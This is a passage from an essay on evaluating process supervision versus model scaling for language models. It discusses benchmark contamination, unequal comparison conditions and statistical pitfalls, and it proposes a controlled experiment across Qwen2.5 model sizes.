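The researchers generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorized. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still learned more from correct rewards than the Llama model did, so it seems to have real mathematical ability as well as a memory of the tests.

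Contamination distorts comparisons most when the models come from different families. In Liu and colleagues' tests, for example, a guided Qwen2.5 model with only 0.5B parameters scored 76.4% on MATH-500, while GPT-4o scored 74.6%. Memorized problems could easily explain a gap that small. The bias should be smaller when researchers compare step and answer rewards on the same Qwen model, because both versions start out having memorized the same problems.

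The guided 3B model and the 405B model it was compared with are both Llama models, which seems to reduce the risk that memorized answers skewed the comparison. But the best verifiers in that study started from Qwen2.5-Math models. A verifier that has memorized a problem's answer could recognize a correct solution without judging its steps. Neither study tested verifiers for memorization, so this is only a possibility.

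Training on the human step labels in PRM800K can cause a different kind of overlap. The MATH test set originally had 5,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of them into their training data and kept the other 500, now known as MATH-500, for testing. Their own comparison kept the two sets separate. But if someone trains a model on PRM800K and then tests it on all 5,000 problems, nine-tenths of the test problems are also in the training data.

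Testing on new problems avoids most of this. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model kept its lead on recent exams, and VibeThinker-3B did well in programming contests held after its training. These results are more trustworthy than another high score on MATH-500, although both tests were small.

### Unequal treatment

In the best-known wins for small models, the small model made many attempts while the large one made only one. Guan and colleagues' 7B rStar-Math system, for example, matched DeepSeek-V3 on MATH and beat it on AIME 2024 only when it used search. Liu and colleagues list the same model without search at 78.4% on MATH and 26.7% on AIME 2024, about 12 points behind DeepSeek-V3 on both tests.

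We can also estimate what guidance would do for the 405B Llama model from results for the Qwen2.5 family, where guidance raised MATH-500 scores by at least 8 points over a single answer at every size, including 72B. A gain of 8 points would take the 405B model from 71.4% to 79.4%, above both figures reported for the guided 3B model. The gain might differ for a Llama model, but the 3B model would keep its lead only if the gain were unusually small.

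Comparing a trained model with an untrained one has a similar effect, as the P2S results showed. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest, for example, Oat-Zero, a 7B model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, 15 points more than the untuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B it started from. But Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 82.9%, so the large gain becomes a small loss if that version is the baseline.

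Choosing a search strategy on the test questions also raises the score. Liu and colleagues explored their search settings on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, then reported their main results on the same two tests. Suppose ten settings are equally good and each AIME score varies by 5 points between runs, about as much as in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests. The best of the ten would score almost 8 points above the true level on average, which is more than the 3B model's lead on that test. Scores from guided search probably vary less than scores from single answers, so the bias may be smaller. Choosing the settings on half of the problems and testing on the other half would remove this bias.

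Small models look equal to large ones on tests that are nearly solved. For example, the guided Qwen2.5 models all scored about 91% on MATH-500. By Wang's rule, the standard error of a gap at that level is about 1.3 points, so the 72B model's 0.8-point lead over the 7B model is compatible with a true lead of about 3 points, or with none. A 3-point lead would matter, because the larger model would be making a third fewer mistakes.

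Some faults instead make extra checking look worse than it is. In the SELF-POT benchmark, Yang and colleagues had five cheap models write three programs for each task and then choose one. This scored 8.6 points lower than answering once, because the system submitted nothing whenever a model failed to name a choice. When the researchers had the system submit the first available program instead, the same programs scored 3.6 points higher than answering once, at no extra cost. A result like the first one could persuade a developer to give up on verification because of a flaw in the surrounding software.

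### A fair experiment

A fair experiment would start with one family of base models, the versions that have had pretraining but no later tuning. Qwen2.5 is a reasonable choice because it comes in many sizes, and fresh test problems would deal with its contamination. Five sizes (1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B) are enough to draw a scaling curve. The researchers would train each size in three ways:

- **No feedback:** the model only imitates a shared set of written solutions.
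- **Outcome supervision:** the model imitates the same solutions, then gets rewards for correct final answers.
- **Process supervision:** the model gets the same training as with outcome supervision, plus scores for its steps.

Three training runs of each kind would produce 45 models. Outcome supervision should use a method that infers credit for individual steps from the results, like GraphGPO, so that process supervision doesn't look better only because it was compared with a crude method. To study guidance as well, the researchers would train an outcome reward model and a process reward model at every size, both on the same solutions. If a larger model labels the steps, the computation it uses should be included in the total.

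Every combination of model size and training method would get the same amount of tuning, such as 20 trial settings on 500 practice problems. The researchers would then fix the settings, the answer-matching rule and the treatment of failed outputs before seeing any test results. Yang and colleagues took similar precautions with SELF-POT by fixing the 350 test tasks in advance, removing every task that a model had been given during development, and including at most one task from each group of related tasks.

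The test would have 1,000 new questions in each of four areas, for instance mathematics, programming, medicine and office tasks for agents. Each question should come from a separate source, because variations on one problem add little information. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a 1.5B model on sets of 100 grade-school problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score between sets was 2.7 points. With ten variations on each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Less information is lost when related questions have less in common. In Qiu's tests on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, 40 tasks from two code repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

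Each model would answer every question 64 times. From these answers, the researchers could calculate how often a model is right on every try, and its accuracy with 1, 4, 16 and 64 attempts when using a majority vote or either verifier to pick the final answer. At 2,000 tokens per answer, generating all the answers would take about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours on chips that sustain 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. Scoring them with both verifiers would triple that. Agent tasks and long reasoning would require more compute, but a well-funded university group could still afford it.

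For each result, the researchers would record the parameters held in memory, the total computation, the price and the waiting time, listing training and labels separately. They would plot accuracy against each of these measures for every model size, so the large models would also be tested with repeated attempts and verifiers.

A solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps, so experts would also grade the steps in 200 solutions with correct answers from each combination of model size and training method, without knowing which model wrote them. If the trace error (the share of these solutions with a faulty step) is around 10%, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points for each combination and 1 point for each training method with all five sizes pooled.

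The main comparisons should be paired and corrected for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026) introduces a free software library for this kind of analysis. Ignoring variation between training runs, Miller's formula implies that 64 answers to each question would be enough to detect a gap of about 3 points within one area, or 1.5 points across all four. A gain as small as the 2.3 points in the P2S experiment would probably be detectable only in the combined results.

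The main result would be the parameter multiplier, measured against the curve for outcome supervision. A multiplier well above 1 at every size and in most areas would favor process supervision, provided that it holds when both models get the same number of attempts and the labels cost less than the larger model would. A multiplier that is close to 1 or shrinks as models grow would favor scaling. Scaling would also be favored if the small model catches up only after so many attempts that the large one is cheaper to run. If the process-trained models had the same accuracy as outcome-trained ones but a much lower trace error, step feedback would be worth paying for to get sound reasoning, even though it replaced no parameters. If the gain from step feedback grew with model size, developers would have good reason to pay for step feedback and larger models together.
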